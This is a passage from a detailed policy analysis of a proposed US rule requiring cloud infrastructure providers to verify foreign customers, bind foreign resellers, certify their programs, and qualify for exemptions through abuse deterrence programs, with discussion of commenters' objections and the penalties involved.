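An exemption for allied governments would be fairly safe, since a provider can usually tell when its customer is a ministry. An exemption by nationality would be riskier, because a Russian attacker would only have to pose as a Canadian, and the provider would have no duty to check. But exempting customers by nationality would spare many harmless ones, and the Secretary might already have been able to do so, because the 2021 order allowed exemptions for specific types of account or customer.

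### When verification fails or takes time

Every program would need procedures for customers whose identity the provider cannot establish. These should cover:

- when to refuse an account
- the terms on which a customer may use an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring
- when to close an account or subject it to other measures after verification has failed
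- what help to offer customers who could not prove their identity or whose information may have been compromised.

The second item conflicts with an earlier paragraph, which requires procedures for verifying foreign customers and beneficial owners "prior to opening the Account". If verification always comes first, nobody will be using an account during verification.

The likely explanation is that the Department took this list from the Treasury's customer identification rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.220, but set an earlier deadline for verification. The bank rule contains a very similar list, including terms for using an account during verification, but it lets banks finish verifying within a reasonable time after opening the account.

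Other parts of the proposal suggest that the Department of Commerce had not decided whether providers should be able to give customers access before verifying them. The Department asked this question in the preamble. Under section 7.304, providers would also report how many accounts they had given to foreign customers whose identity remained unverified, along with each account's start date and planned shutdown date. Such accounts could exist for other reasons, such as a failed later check, but the form reads as though provisional access were normal.

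BSA asked the Department to allow access during verification. Customers expect to start using a cloud server right away, and if American companies made them wait, some would go to a foreign company that didn't. But the 2021 order responded to attackers who use a server briefly and move on, and even a few days of unrestricted access would give them the time they need. The restricted permissions mentioned in the rule text are a reasonable compromise. For instance, a new customer could install and test software, and the provider could limit outgoing traffic until verification was complete.

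The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was also concerned that people living under repressive governments, who may have good reasons to hide their identity, might lose access to American services. The rule text leaves some room for them by letting a provider put an unverified account under additional monitoring instead of closing it, and by requiring the provider's identification program to cover redress. It is unclear whether providers would make that effort for a customer paying a few dollars a month.

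### Keeping the records

The provider would have to record all the identifying information it obtained about a foreign customer or beneficial owner. It would also have to keep a copy or description of each document it relied on, a description of any other verification methods and their results, and an account of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records could see them, and the provider would have to protect them by encryption or other means. It could share them with outsiders only where the law or the rule allowed.

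Under the proposed rule's definition, a customer identification program should cover how the provider will notify customers about the disclosure of their information. Section 7.302 does not include this requirement, so the contents and timing of the notice are unclear.

Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The proposed rule doesn't specify which date applies if they differ. If a customer last used an account in March 2025 and the provider closed it in March 2026, the two years could end in March 2027 or March 2028, so a cautious provider would keep the records until the later date.

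The Department of Commerce chose a two-year retention period to give investigators time to obtain the records after they suspect an account of malicious activity. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. It pointed out that NIST, which is part of the same Department, advises organizations to keep personal information only as long as they need it. It also pointed out that stored customer records are a target for thieves. CDT also called the period disproportionate, because the duty would apply to every foreign customer, not only suspicious ones.

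Ninety days is too short because victims may not discover a break-in for months, and investigators then have to trace it to a particular server and obtain legal process. CDT's suggestion of keeping less information for less time is more promising. A provider could, for example, delete copies of passports soon after checking them and keep the name, payment details and IP address log for the full two years. The proposed rule already permits deleting the copies, because it accepts a description of a document in place of a copy.

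### Conflict with foreign privacy law

Many foreign customers live in countries with strict privacy laws. The best known, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to have a legal ground for handling personal data and to collect only what they need. CDT and CCIA argued that the proposed collection and retention would conflict with the second requirement, known as data minimization. SIIA warned more generally that the proposed duties might exceed what foreign data protection law authorizes.

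The Department of Commerce said in one sentence of the preamble that it had tried to respect American and international obligations. It gave two possible grounds, that the law does not protect the information in question or that an exemption allows providers to collect it. It did not identify the unprotected information or the exemptions.

The claim that the information is unprotected is hard to defend, because some privacy laws cover most of the items on the Department's list. Voci pointed out that many cover names and addresses, and some also cover email and IP addresses.

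The claim about exemptions is more plausible but needs an argument. Under the GDPR, a legal duty justifies handling data only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American regulation would not qualify. A provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", such as preventing abuse of its servers, and show that these outweigh the customer's privacy. It might well succeed for a name and a payment record, but two years of access logs for every European customer, with no sign of wrongdoing, would be harder to justify.

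Voci and SIIA worried that new American demands for Europeans' data could endanger the agreement on transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. The European Commission had approved that agreement only in July 2023, after the EU's highest court struck down its predecessor in a case known as Schrems II. For the identity records alone, this fear seems exaggerated. Providers would keep the records, and the stated purpose was to help with law enforcement requests, not to send customers' files to the government routinely. The separate AI training reports are a more likely source of trouble because they would go straight to the Department.

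CCIA also counted sixteen US states with comprehensive privacy laws. These laws matter less because a valid federal regulation overrides conflicting state law.

### Rechecking customers and existing accounts

A program would also need procedures requiring customers to tell the provider when they add beneficial owners, and requiring the provider to verify periodically that the information it holds is still accurate. The rule text does not specify how often the provider must do this.

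The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called full compliance practically impossible because providers would have to keep updating and verifying the same long list of details for every beneficial owner. The rule text is less demanding, since it calls for "risk-based" follow-up. A provider could reasonably recheck a customer when something changes, such as the payment source or login country, and recheck other accounts less often, but this is a guess about what the Department would accept.

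The proposed rule also leaves unclear what providers would have to do about customers they already had when it took effect. The 2021 order covered both opening new accounts and maintaining existing ones. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce wrote that providers would collect information from "existing and prospective customers", but then described these as people who have applied for an account. The rule text requires providers to collect and verify information about "potential" customers before an account opens. The Department's cost estimate, which allows 20 minutes per check, counts only new accounts.

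Under a strict reading of the rule text, a provider could leave existing customers alone until their first periodic review, and then check only the information they had already provided. Under the preamble's broader reading, it would have to contact all of them and ask for details that many had never given. SIIA expected the AI training reports to force providers to renegotiate existing contracts. Identity checks could do the same, since an old contract may not oblige a customer to reveal its owners.

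As its main concession, the Department expected to give providers up to a year after a final rule to comply. Providers could write to all their customers in that time, but some customers might not reply. Under the rule text, each provider would decide in its own program whether to close the accounts of paying customers who did not reply but had done nothing suspicious.

If a foreign customer returned to an account after more than two years away, the provider might already have deleted the customer's records. The Department of Commerce asked whether providers should then have to request the same information again.

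## Holding foreign resellers to the same checks

If a Dutch company rents a hundred servers from an American provider and rents them out to its own customers, the provider may never learn who uses any particular server. An attacker who wants to avoid the provider's identity checks could go to a reseller that doesn't check identities. Section 7.303 of the proposed rule would let American providers supply foreign resellers only if the resellers ran their own customer identification programs.

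The case for this duty is fairly strong. Checks on direct customers would achieve little if an attacker could avoid them by renting the same servers through a reseller that keeps no records. An American regulator has little power over a hosting company in Rotterdam, but it can tell the company's American supplier whom to sell to. The reseller is also best placed to check customers, since it deals with them directly.

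### What "in whole or in part" means

The Department of Commerce took its definition of a foreign reseller from the 2023 order. It is a foreign person who has opened an IaaS account to provide IaaS products "subsequently, in whole or in part, to a third party". The phrase "in whole or in part" has at least three possible meanings:

- The reseller passes on part of a product, for example by splitting one physical machine into twenty virtual servers.
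- The reseller passes on some of the servers in its account and keeps the rest for its own use.
- The reseller builds a rented server into something larger, so that infrastructure is only part of what its customers buy.

The rule has to cover the first two meanings, because otherwise a reseller could avoid it by keeping one server for itself. The wording counts against the third meaning, because what the third party receives must still be an IaaS product, on which that party can run software it chooses. The third meaning would also make almost every foreign online business that rents American servers a reseller.

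The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the proposal gives no guidance on when combining rented capacity with other functions turns resale into a different service. It also doubted that the definition of "Reseller Account", which refers to a person who will offer "those products" to someone else, limits the duties. The coalition was partly right. The rule defines a reseller as someone with a reseller account, but section 7.303 uses the term "foreign reseller", which has its own definition that doesn't mention reseller accounts. Adding the word "those" to the definition of "foreign reseller" would remove much of the doubt.

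### Three companies that rent American servers

The Dutch company is a foreign reseller under any interpretation. Its whole business is renting servers, putting its own brand on them and renting them out to people who install whatever they like.

It is harder to tell whether a managed-service firm is a foreign reseller. Suppose a firm in Poland runs computer systems for local businesses on American servers. If it rents the servers in its own name and its clients can log in and install programs, it is a reseller, because the definition of IaaS includes managed products. If its clients can only restore files from a backup, the firm is probably not a reseller, because they cannot run software. If a client holds the American account and the firm only administers it, the client is the American provider's own customer, and the provider checks it directly. The same firm might have all three arrangements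 with different clients, and the provider would have trouble telling them apart.

The third company, in Brazil, sells a payroll program that runs on rented American servers. Its customers enter salaries and upload spreadsheets but cannot run their own programs, so the company is not a reseller under the rule text. However, the Department of Commerce describes IaaS more broadly in the preamble, and under that description the payroll program is itself IaaS and the company is reselling it. BSA's proposed exclusion of software as a service would remove this doubt, because the payroll program would not count as infrastructure. If the company let customers upload their own scripts, its status would be uncertain again.

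The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared the rule would reach much further, even to websites where users upload résumés or type into a comment box, reasoning that everything users submit is encoded in software. This is far-fetched, because people who post comments do not run them on the server. Its concern about domain registrars is stronger. The Department excluded domain registration from IaaS but included name resolution, and the two are often sold together. A foreign registrar that buys resolution from an American company and bundles it with the domain names it sells could count as a reseller. The coalition asked the Department to clarify that the bundle would not count as IaaS.

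The definition also depends on why the customer opened the account, so it may not cover a foreign company that rents servers for its own use and starts reselling them a year later. Section 7.303 applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" resale, so the Department apparently wanted to reach informal arrangements too. But a provider whose terms forbid resale arguably does not allow it, and the rule does not expressly require providers to look for customers who resell in secret.

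### Resellers who rent from other resellers

Suppose a host in Serbia rents virtual servers from the Dutch company and rents them out to its own customers. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce described a foreign reseller as someone with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". The Serbian host has no such account. The Dutch company would have to verify the host and its owners, but nobody would have to verify the people using the servers, so an attacker could avoid the checks by renting from the host.

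The rule text leads to the opposite result because it does not specify whose account the reseller must hold. An IaaS account is any formal business relationship set up to provide IaaS products in which someone records the details of the transactions. The Serbian host has such a relationship with the Dutch company, so it is a foreign reseller, and the American provider must make the host run an identification program. Yet the provider has no contract with the host and may not know it exists.

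Under a workable rule, the provider's contract with the Dutch company would include the duty and require the company to impose it on anyone it supplied for resale. The Department may have had something like this in mind, because the certification form that providers must submit for each reseller calls for a list of foreign resellers, which a pure reseller could have only if it had resellers beneath it. But the Department probably designed the form for American providers and reused it, and section 7.303 does not mention longer chains.

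### How information would travel

The Dutch company's program would have to cover nearly everything that an American provider's covers, from beneficial owners to record keeping. It would also have to separate US persons from foreign ones, and its Dutch customers would count as foreign. The company would therefore have to verify a local bakery in Rotterdam, while an American expatriate would be exempt once the company had established her citizenship.

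The American provider would have to keep a copy of the reseller's written program and report on it to the Department. Before supplying a new foreign reseller, the provider would have to notify the Department that the reseller's program was in place.

| From | To | What passes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| End customer | Foreign reseller | Identifying details, and any documents the reseller asks for | Before the account opens |
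| Foreign reseller | American provider | The written program and the information for the certification form | Before supply to a new reseller begins, then every year |
| American provider | Department | A certification form covering the reseller | Before supply to a new reseller begins, then every year |
| American provider | Department | A copy of the reseller's written program | Within ten calendar days of a request |

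The end customer's name normally stays with the reseller. The provider and the Department receive a description of how the reseller checks its customers, along with some figures about its business. The main exception is reports of AI training, which would identify the customer to the Department.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected serious commercial harm if resellers had to share customers' details with their suppliers. For the most part, section 7.303 would not require this. The certification form includes the number and locations of a reseller's customers, which a reseller might still dislike giving to a supplier that competes with it, but this reveals much less than a customer list would.

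The recordkeeping rule strengthens the objection. The Department of Commerce said a program's records must cover customers who buy from a foreign reseller, but it required only "U.S. IaaS providers" to keep those records for two years. Read literally, this means either that the American provider must store the reseller's customer files, which the reseller would have to hand over, or that the reseller can delete them at any time. The Department probably meant each company to keep its own files for two years.

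If so, an investigator who subpoenas the American provider would still learn only the Dutch company's name, but the Dutch company would now have records the investigator could request. Section 7.303 does not oblige a reseller to answer American investigators. Dutch authorities would probably help get the records, but a government that tolerates hackers would not, so the duty would work best in countries where investigators already have the most help.

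CCIA warned that foreign governments could demand resellers' customer records and use them against dissidents or journalists. Resellers in repressive countries would be especially exposed because they must obey local law. CCIA also noted that resellers would have to collect customers' details even when the servers were outside the United States, because the rule's definition of a US product includes any product a US person owns. The case for checks is weaker there, since renting a server in Frankfurt does not make an attacker's traffic look American.

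### Which standards a reseller must meet

Four provisions of the rule text identify the paragraphs of section 7.302 that apply to a reseller's program, and they do not agree.

| Provision | Paragraphs of section 7.302 |
|---|---|
| 7.302(c), which introduces the reseller duty | (c), (d) and (e) |
| 7.303(b), which sets the program's requirements | (d), (e) and (f) |
| 7.303(e), on failures and termination | (c), (d) and (e) |
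| 7.305(a), on inspections | (b) to (f) |

All four include paragraph (d), on verifying identity, and paragraph (e), on records. They differ on paragraph (b), which requires a program to suit the company's size and risks, and on paragraph (f), which requires periodic rechecking. Paragraph (c) sets out the reseller duty itself, so requiring a reseller's program to comply with it is close to circular.

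If the Dutch company verifies every new customer carefully but never checks them again, it fails the test in section 7.303(b) and would fail an inspection. It still passes the test in section 7.303(e), which sets out when the provider must drop a reseller. The provider could therefore be in breach for allowing the omission and still be unsure whether it had to end the relationship.

One likely explanation is that the Department of Commerce added paragraph (c) late. Without it, the paragraphs on verification, records and rechecking would have been (c), (d) and (e), the three that section 7.303(e) lists. A late addition does not explain why paragraph (c) itself leaves out rechecking. The Department wrote in the preamble that a reseller's program must meet the requirements for American providers' programs, so a cautious provider would have insisted that its resellers meet all of them.

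### When the provider must drop a reseller

If a provider receives evidence that a foreign reseller has failed to maintain or implement its program, or has not made good-faith efforts to prevent malicious use, the provider must "take steps to close" the reseller's account and, if relevant, report the malicious activity to the authorities. The provider must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use.

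The Department of Commerce described a harsher duty in the preamble, where evidence of a failure is enough to require termination within 30 days, with no mention of fixing the problem. SIIA similarly summarized the proposal as a duty to terminate any noncompliant reseller within 30 days. If the Dutch company let its checks lapse for a week and then resumed them, it could keep its supplier under the rule text but would lose it under the preamble.

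The preamble, however, requires the provider to close only the accounts "associated with the activity", while the rule text refers to the reseller's whole account. Closing the Dutch company's entire account would shut down the servers of all its customers, including those who had done nothing wrong. The rule text also requires the provider to start closing the account as soon as evidence arrives, which makes little sense if the reseller is supposed to have a chance to fix the problem. Perhaps "take steps" means only that the provider should warn the reseller, but the Department did not explain the phrase.

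The start of the 30 days is also unclear. If the provider receives evidence on 1 March and learns on 20 March that the reseller has not acted on it, the deadline could be 31 March or 19 April. The later date would leave the reseller with no fixed time to act. But the provider could not postpone the deadline by ignoring the reseller's inaction, because the rule's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts.

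BSA asked the Department to remove the good-faith test. It argued that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems to judge how hard it is trying, and that they have no clear way to assess whether a relationship increases the risk of abuse. The second objection is stronger, since almost any reseller adds some risk. BSA overstated the difficulty of judging good faith. A provider receives complaints about the addresses it has rented out and can tell whether a reseller answers them, so a final rule could have defined bad faith as repeated failure to act on credible complaints.

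The Department wrote a better procedure for resellers that fail to report AI training. Under section 7.308(f), the provider notifies the reseller of the alleged violation and asks for written evidence that it has complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still does not comply, the provider suspends supply until it receives adequate assurances. Using the same steps in section 7.303 would have resolved most of these contradictions, but the Department would still have needed to set a deadline for the reseller's reply.

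Termination would also be difficult in practice. *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), a law firm's summary for clients, listed the challenges of investigating resellers and the commercial effects of dropping them among the proposal's key ambiguities. An existing contract may run for years and give the provider no right to end it if the reseller lacks an identification program. Renegotiating it would temporarily disrupt business, and SIIA gave the same warning about the AI reports. An American court would probably excuse a provider that stopped supplying a reseller because federal law required it, but a Dutch court might not.

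Resellers would also have some bargaining power in those negotiations. If Voci was right that foreign providers rarely verify identity, the Dutch company would be competing with local hosts that don't ask customers for identification, and it could look for a supplier outside the United States. The Department asked commenters what checks American providers already required of their foreign resellers. It expected to allow a year for the change so that providers could educate their resellers and collect information from them.

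## Certifying the program, inspections and penalties

The Department of Commerce would rely mainly on providers to report whether they and their resellers were checking customers. Under section 7.304, each provider would describe its customer identification program on a certification form, attest that the program met the rule's standards, and recertify every year.

Providers would send in the program itself only if the Department of Commerce requested it. The Department asked commenters whether it should instead receive and approve every program. Providers would then have known in advance whether their checks were good enough, but officials would have had to read a program from every American provider, and perhaps from every foreign reseller.

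### What the form contains

Some of the form is routine, such as how the provider verifies identities, how many employees work on IaaS and whom the Department should contact. These items are more demanding:

- the tools the provider uses to detect malicious cyber activity, and how it uses them
- the tools it uses to detect the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks
- its number of customers, and a description of its customer bases in foreign countries
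- the number and locations of its "foreign beneficial owners"
- a list of all its foreign resellers
- the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity it has not verified.

For each unverified customer, the provider would have to give the date it opened the account, its plan and timeline for verifying the customer, and anything else it knew about the account. It would also have to say when it would close the account if verification kept failing, and how it would stop the customer from opening another one.

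The shutdown date is stricter than section 7.302, which lets a provider keep an unverified account open under additional monitoring. Stopping customers from coming back would be difficult, because a provider that never learned who someone was may not recognize the same person under a new name. The provider could block the old email address and payment card, but an attacker can replace both.

The questions about detection tools are odd because section 7.302 doesn't require providers to have such tools. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers, so they cannot tell when someone is training an AI model. A provider without detection tools could truthfully answer "none", but that answer might prompt an inspection.

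The item on beneficial owners is ambiguous. "The IaaS provider's foreign beneficial owners" sounds like it refers to foreigners who own the provider, but the rule defines a beneficial owner as someone who owns or controls a customer. The Department probably meant the customers' owners, but a provider could report either number in good faith.

BSA wanted to remove the items on customer numbers and foreign customer bases. It argued that malicious activity is carried out by specific attackers rather than groups of customers. It also said that collecting broad business information would undermine trust in American providers and weaken the US government's position when it objects to similar demands by other governments.

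The point about other governments is sound, but the customer total has some use, because fifty unverified accounts would be far more worrying at a host with 200 customers than at one with two million. The Department could have asked instead for the proportion of foreign accounts that were unverified, which would reveal less about the business.

SIIA warned, mostly about the AI provisions, that "mounds of data" of little relevance could overwhelm the Department's enforcement staff. The reseller duty makes this more likely, because a provider would have to submit the same information for each foreign reseller as for itself. A provider with 200 foreign resellers would have to submit 201 sets of answers a year, although it could compile the resellers' answers into one filing.

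The forms would also be valuable to thieves, because they would give the government a file describing how each American cloud company detects intruders. CDT warned about theft of customer records, and the danger is just as real for this file. Section 7.304 contains no provision for protecting it.

### Annual certifications and updates

A provider could submit its annual certification up to 60 days before the anniversary of the last one. If it certified on 1 June, it could file the next certification between 2 April and 1 June of the following year. Filing early would make the deadline after that earlier too, because each deadline falls one year after the previous filing.

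Each annual certification would update the form. The provider would also attest that it had:

- reviewed its program
- updated the program for any changes in its services
- updated it for any changes in the "threat landscape"
- ensured that it complied with the rule
- tracked how often it failed to verify a customer
- recorded how it resolved each failure.

The attestation about threats is hard to make honestly. The Department defined the threat landscape as the broad environment of geopolitical, economic and technological factors that a provider must evaluate when designing its checks. A web host with ten employees would have to attest that it had accounted for "any changes" in that landscape, even though it cannot know whether it has.

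In the preamble, the Department wrote that providers would report how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer in the previous calendar year, but the rule text would only require a provider to attest that it kept count. If a provider turned away 300 applicants because it couldn't verify them, the Department might never learn that number, even though it would be one of the better measures of whether the checks were having any effect.

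BSA asked the Department to drop annual certification and require notice only of significant changes. It expected most annual filings to contain little new information and thought the Department would need many more employees to review them. BSA probably overstates the burden on a provider with one program and few resellers, which would have little to update. An annual signature also gives someone at the company a reason to check that the program still works. BSA's objection is stronger where resellers are involved, because a provider would have to gather new information from each of them every year.

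Providers would have to report some changes between annual filings. These include a significant change in business operations or corporate structure, a material change to an identification program, and a new contact person for the provider's program or a reseller's. The rule text sets no deadline for these notices. In the preamble, the Department described a broader duty to report "any updates" to a program, which would include minor corrections.

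An accurate certification could also become false if the provider fails to report a change. Under section 7.309, a statement to the Department continues in effect until the provider corrects it. A provider that certified in June that it checked passports, then stopped checking them in September without notifying the Department, would be making a false statement from September on.

A newly established provider would have to submit the form before giving any foreign customer an account. It would not have to wait for a reply, so it could open foreign customers' accounts the same day.

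### Inspections and audits

Section 7.305 lets the Department request a copy of any provider's written program, or of its foreign resellers' programs, and gives the provider ten calendar days to comply. If the Department finds shortcomings, it notifies the provider, which must fix them within a "reasonable" period set by the Department and resubmit the program. This inspection is a review of documents, and the section does not mention visits to a provider's premises or access to its systems.

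The Department could also conduct wider compliance assessments, every year or whenever it saw fit. It would have sole discretion over their timing and manner, and over which providers posed enough risk to assess. It could use the certification forms, public information or anything else it obtained. The listed risk criteria are:

- whether foreign attackers are using the provider's or reseller's services, or are likely to
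- whether a foreign person is using them, or is likely to, to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks
- whether the provider has failed to submit a certification or to carry out measures the Department recommended.

These criteria exclude few companies. Any large cloud provider is likely to have some attackers among its customers, and the AI criterion covers foreign companies with lawful plans. The Department could also use criteria not on the list. Providers would therefore have little basis for predicting or contesting an assessment.

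As part of an assessment, the Department could request an audit of the provider's identification procedures. The rule text does not specify who would carry out the audit, who would pay for it or which records the auditor could see. The Department asked commenters whether it should require internal or third-party audits.

CCIA (2024) shared CDT's worry that providers would keep Americans' data in case of an audit. It pointed out that the Justice Department was trying to keep large collections of Americans' data away from hostile countries, and that the new records would give those countries more to steal. A request for the written program would not lead providers to keep such data, because the program describes procedures and contains no customer files. An audit might, if the auditor wanted proof that each American customer was American. The Commerce Department could have reduced the risk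 by limiting auditors to a sample of foreign accounts.

After an assessment, the Department could recommend remedial measures, and it is unclear whether a provider could refuse them. The word "recommend" suggests that it could, but refusing is a risk criterion, and section 7.309 prohibits failing to comply with the Department's "notices or orders". A provider that received a letter of recommendations would have to guess whether the letter counted as a notice.

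The Department could also refer a transaction or class of transactions for review under subpart B of Part 7, its existing procedure for blocking or restricting technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries such as China and Russia. That procedure is designed for risks from foreign suppliers, so it would suit a provider that ran its cloud on suspect Chinese equipment better than one that was careless about its customers' identities.

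The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the two full-time employees the Department had planned for could monitor compliance at all. If the rule covered thousands of companies, as the coalition expected, two people could not read all the forms, let alone conduct many assessments. Most providers would then face a small chance of inspection, and deterring violations would depend mostly on the penalties.

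### What would count as a violation

Section 7.309 prohibits failing to maintain an identification program, continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that has none, and failing to submit a required report or certification. It also prohibits serving a foreign person in breach of a condition set by the Department, failing to suspend a reseller when the AI reporting rules require it, and attempting or assisting many of these violations.

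The section also prohibits false or misleading statements to the Department, including those made "indirectly through any other person". A provider can violate the ban on false certifications without knowing that a certification is false. If the Dutch reseller claimed to check passports and did not, the American provider could violate the rule by passing the claim on. This gives providers a reason to verify what resellers tell them, but it could also penalize a provider that a reseller deceived.

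### Civil penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater. The adjusted figure is $377,700, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget director (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. A government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data for the calculation.

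The transaction's value affects the maximum penalty only when the transaction is worth more than $188,850. Suppose the American provider knows that the Dutch company has abandoned its identification program, but keeps supplying it for a year longer than it should. The Dutch company pays $40,000 a month, or $480,000 over the year. If the Department treats the year as one transaction and one violation, the maximum penalty is twice that amount, or $960,000.

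If the Department treats each month as a separate violation, the maximum is $377,700 a month, or $4,532,400 for the year, because $377,700 is more than twice the monthly payment ($80,000). The table compares this case with that of a small reseller that pays $500 a month.

| How the Department counts | Reseller paying $40,000 a month | Reseller paying $500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for the year | $960,000 | $377,700 |
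| Twelve monthly violations | $4,532,400 | $4,532,400 |

Section 7.309 does not explain how to count violations. The penalties are maximums, and the Department could impose much less, but a provider would risk at least $377,700 by keeping a reseller that brings in $6,000 a year. That would encourage providers to drop small foreign resellers even when they had no particular reason to suspect them.

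Before imposing a penalty, the Department would have to send a notice explaining the violation and the proposed amount. The recipient would have 30 calendar days to submit a written petition against the penalty, and the Secretary would have 30 days from receiving the petition to make a final decision. The section provides for no hearing or independent reviewer. If the recipient did not pay, the government could sue for the money in federal court.

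### Criminal penalties

Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The section also cites a general federal law under which knowingly lying to the government can bring up to five years in prison.

In the preamble, the Department wrote that "intentionally or knowingly" violating the rule could lead to criminal penalties. That sounds broader than the rule text, which refers to willful violations. Someone can knowingly do something without realizing it is illegal, and courts usually require more than that for a violation to be willful. A compliance officer who misread the rule should therefore be safe from prosecution, although the preamble's wording leaves some doubt.

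BSA called the criminal penalties disproportionate and asked the Department to remove them, arguing that civil penalties were sufficient and that the threat of prison would favor foreign providers. But the criminal penalties come from IEEPA, so deleting the paragraph about them from the rule would not have removed them. The Department could instead have explained when it would refer a case to prosecutors.

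### The missing protection for good faith

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that providers would have no assurance that the Department accepted their choices until it was too late to change them. When discussing exemptions, Voci asked the Department not to add financial liability for providers that pursue good security practices.

Section 7.305 partly addresses the coalition's concern by giving a provider a chance to fix a written program that falls short. But failing to maintain a proper program is itself a violation under section 7.309, and no provision prevents the Department from penalizing a provider for the period before the fix. The Department could have promised not to penalize a provider that had reasonably assessed its risks and corrected any shortcomings on time. That promise would have been much narrower than the coalition's own safe harbors.

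Providers also get no protection for reporting their own mistakes. Under section 7.310, anyone who learns of a likely violation may report it to the Department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. But such a report does not count as a "voluntary self-disclosure" under the export control rules, which can reduce a penalty. A provider that found 40 unverified accounts missing from its last certification would have to correct the form, with no assurance that reporting the error would count in its favor.

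## Applying for an exemption through an abuse deterrence program

Under section 7.306, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from most of the duties described so far, including identifying its foreign customers, if it runs an abuse deterrence program. Such a program consists of written procedures for detecting signs of malicious activity on the provider's accounts and acting on them. The Department of Commerce based this procedure on the 2021 order's provision for exempting companies with good security practices.

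### What a program must contain

The program centers on "red flags", which the Department of Commerce defined as patterns, practices or specific activities that indicate possible malicious cyber activity. Each provider would choose its own red flags after considering the following.

| What to consider | Examples in the rule text |
|---|---|
| Risk factors | Types of account, how customers open and reach them, how the provider monitors them, past experience of abuse |
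| Sources | Earlier incidents, unfixed vulnerabilities, known methods of attack, warnings from others |
| Categories | Suspicious identity information, unusual account activity, notices from customers, victims or police |

The provider would then need reasonable procedures to detect these flags, respond to them, and update the list as attackers' methods and its own products change. Responses could range from monitoring an account or contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying law enforcement. The provider could also decide that a flag needs no response.

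The board of directors, a board committee or a designated senior manager would have to approve the first written program and help oversee it. The provider would also have to train its staff as needed and supervise its resellers. The program would only have to suit the provider's size, complexity and products, so the owner could probably approve it alone at a host with ten employees.

The Department seems to have adapted this scheme from the federal Red Flags Rule, 16 CFR 681.1, and its guidelines, under which lenders look for signs of identity theft. The two schemes have nearly identical structures, including approval by the board, but some borrowed details fit cloud services badly. For example, one suggested response is to reopen an account under a new number, which helps a customer whose account was hijacked but doesn't stop one who rented the server to attack someone.

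### From a stolen card to a closed account

Suppose someone uses a stolen American credit card to rent a small virtual server and scan networks, which means contacting thousands of computers to find one with a weakness. The provider has had trouble before with cheap servers that new customers can rent online within minutes. Its program's red flags for such accounts therefore include a customer location that doesn't match the billing address and connections to an unusually large number of computers.

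The first flag appears at sign-up. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes how providers compare a new customer's IP address, location, email domain and payment details. If something looks wrong, a provider may ask the customer to turn off a VPN or show identification to a camera. In this case, the card's billing address is in Ohio and the customer connects through a VPN. He turns it off when asked but then connects through a hacked home router in Ohio, so his apparent location matches the billing address. The provider opens the account and limits it to one server.

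Three hours later the server starts scanning. The provider can detect this from the number and destinations of the outgoing connections, without reading anything stored on the server. Security firms also scan networks, with the owners' permission, so closing the account immediately might punish a legitimate customer. A proportionate response is to block the outgoing connections and ask the customer for an explanation.

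The customer doesn't answer, and the next day the real cardholder disputes the payment. The provider closes the account, saves its logs and notifies law enforcement. It then updates its program, for example by having its detection system also look for a short time between sign-up and scanning.

Malicious customers who generate little activity are harder to detect. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that attackers' accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave normally. One provider told them that attackers run very light workloads and spread them across several companies. A server that relays an intruder's commands a few times a week would not trigger the scanning flag, even though disguising the origin of an attack is one of the main abuses the proposed rule was meant to address.

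### The data-sharing consortium

Sharing information could help with these quieter customers, since each provider sees only part of what an attacker does. The Department of Commerce would therefore give an applicant credit for joining a consortium that develops "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", or ways to learn from customer data without exposing the customers. The consortium would also offer tools and expertise to smaller providers. The rule text calls it "the consortium" but does not identify an existing one or specify who would set it up.

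Kelly and Saade recommended that the consortium be a nonprofit trade association that would start with American providers of all sizes and later admit reputable foreign providers and security firms. Microsoft paid for part of their work, and most of their working group came from providers, so the design reflects what the industry was willing to accept. Government agencies would exchange tips with the consortium but not be standing members. Otherwise, Kelly and Saade warned, people might see it as a surveillance program or as an agent of the government, which would raise constitutional questions.

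The members would use federated learning, a way to train a shared machine-learning model without pooling the data:

1. Each member downloads the same detection model and trains it on its own records of abuse.
2. It sends the resulting changes in the model's parameters, but not the records, to a central server.
3. The server combines the changes from all members and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats.

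The provider in the example could then help other members recognize accounts like the scanner's without sharing the cardholder's details. Members could also add random noise to their updates to protect customers further, though this might make the model less accurate.

There is little evidence of how well this would work for cloud accounts. Kelly and Saade cite a 2020 study by Khramtsova and colleagues on detecting harmful web links, in which federated learning improved participants' detection by 8 to 15 percent on average. Cloud accounts would be harder to compare than links because each provider records them differently. Members would first have to agree on a common format. An attacker might also infiltrate a member and train the shared model on false examples.

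Kelly and Saade expected the consortium to begin with informal exchanges and add the technology later. The first applicants for exemptions would probably have had no working consortium to join.

### Making the application

A provider would apply by sending the Secretary a written description of its program. The Secretary could ask for more information and would have to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, as well as the Director of National Intelligence. The decision would depend on five factors:

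- whether the program's size and complexity suit the provider's products
- whether the program is robust enough at deterring, detecting and responding to red flags
- whether the provider oversees its resellers effectively
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement, within the law, by supplying forensic information
- whether it takes part in the consortium.

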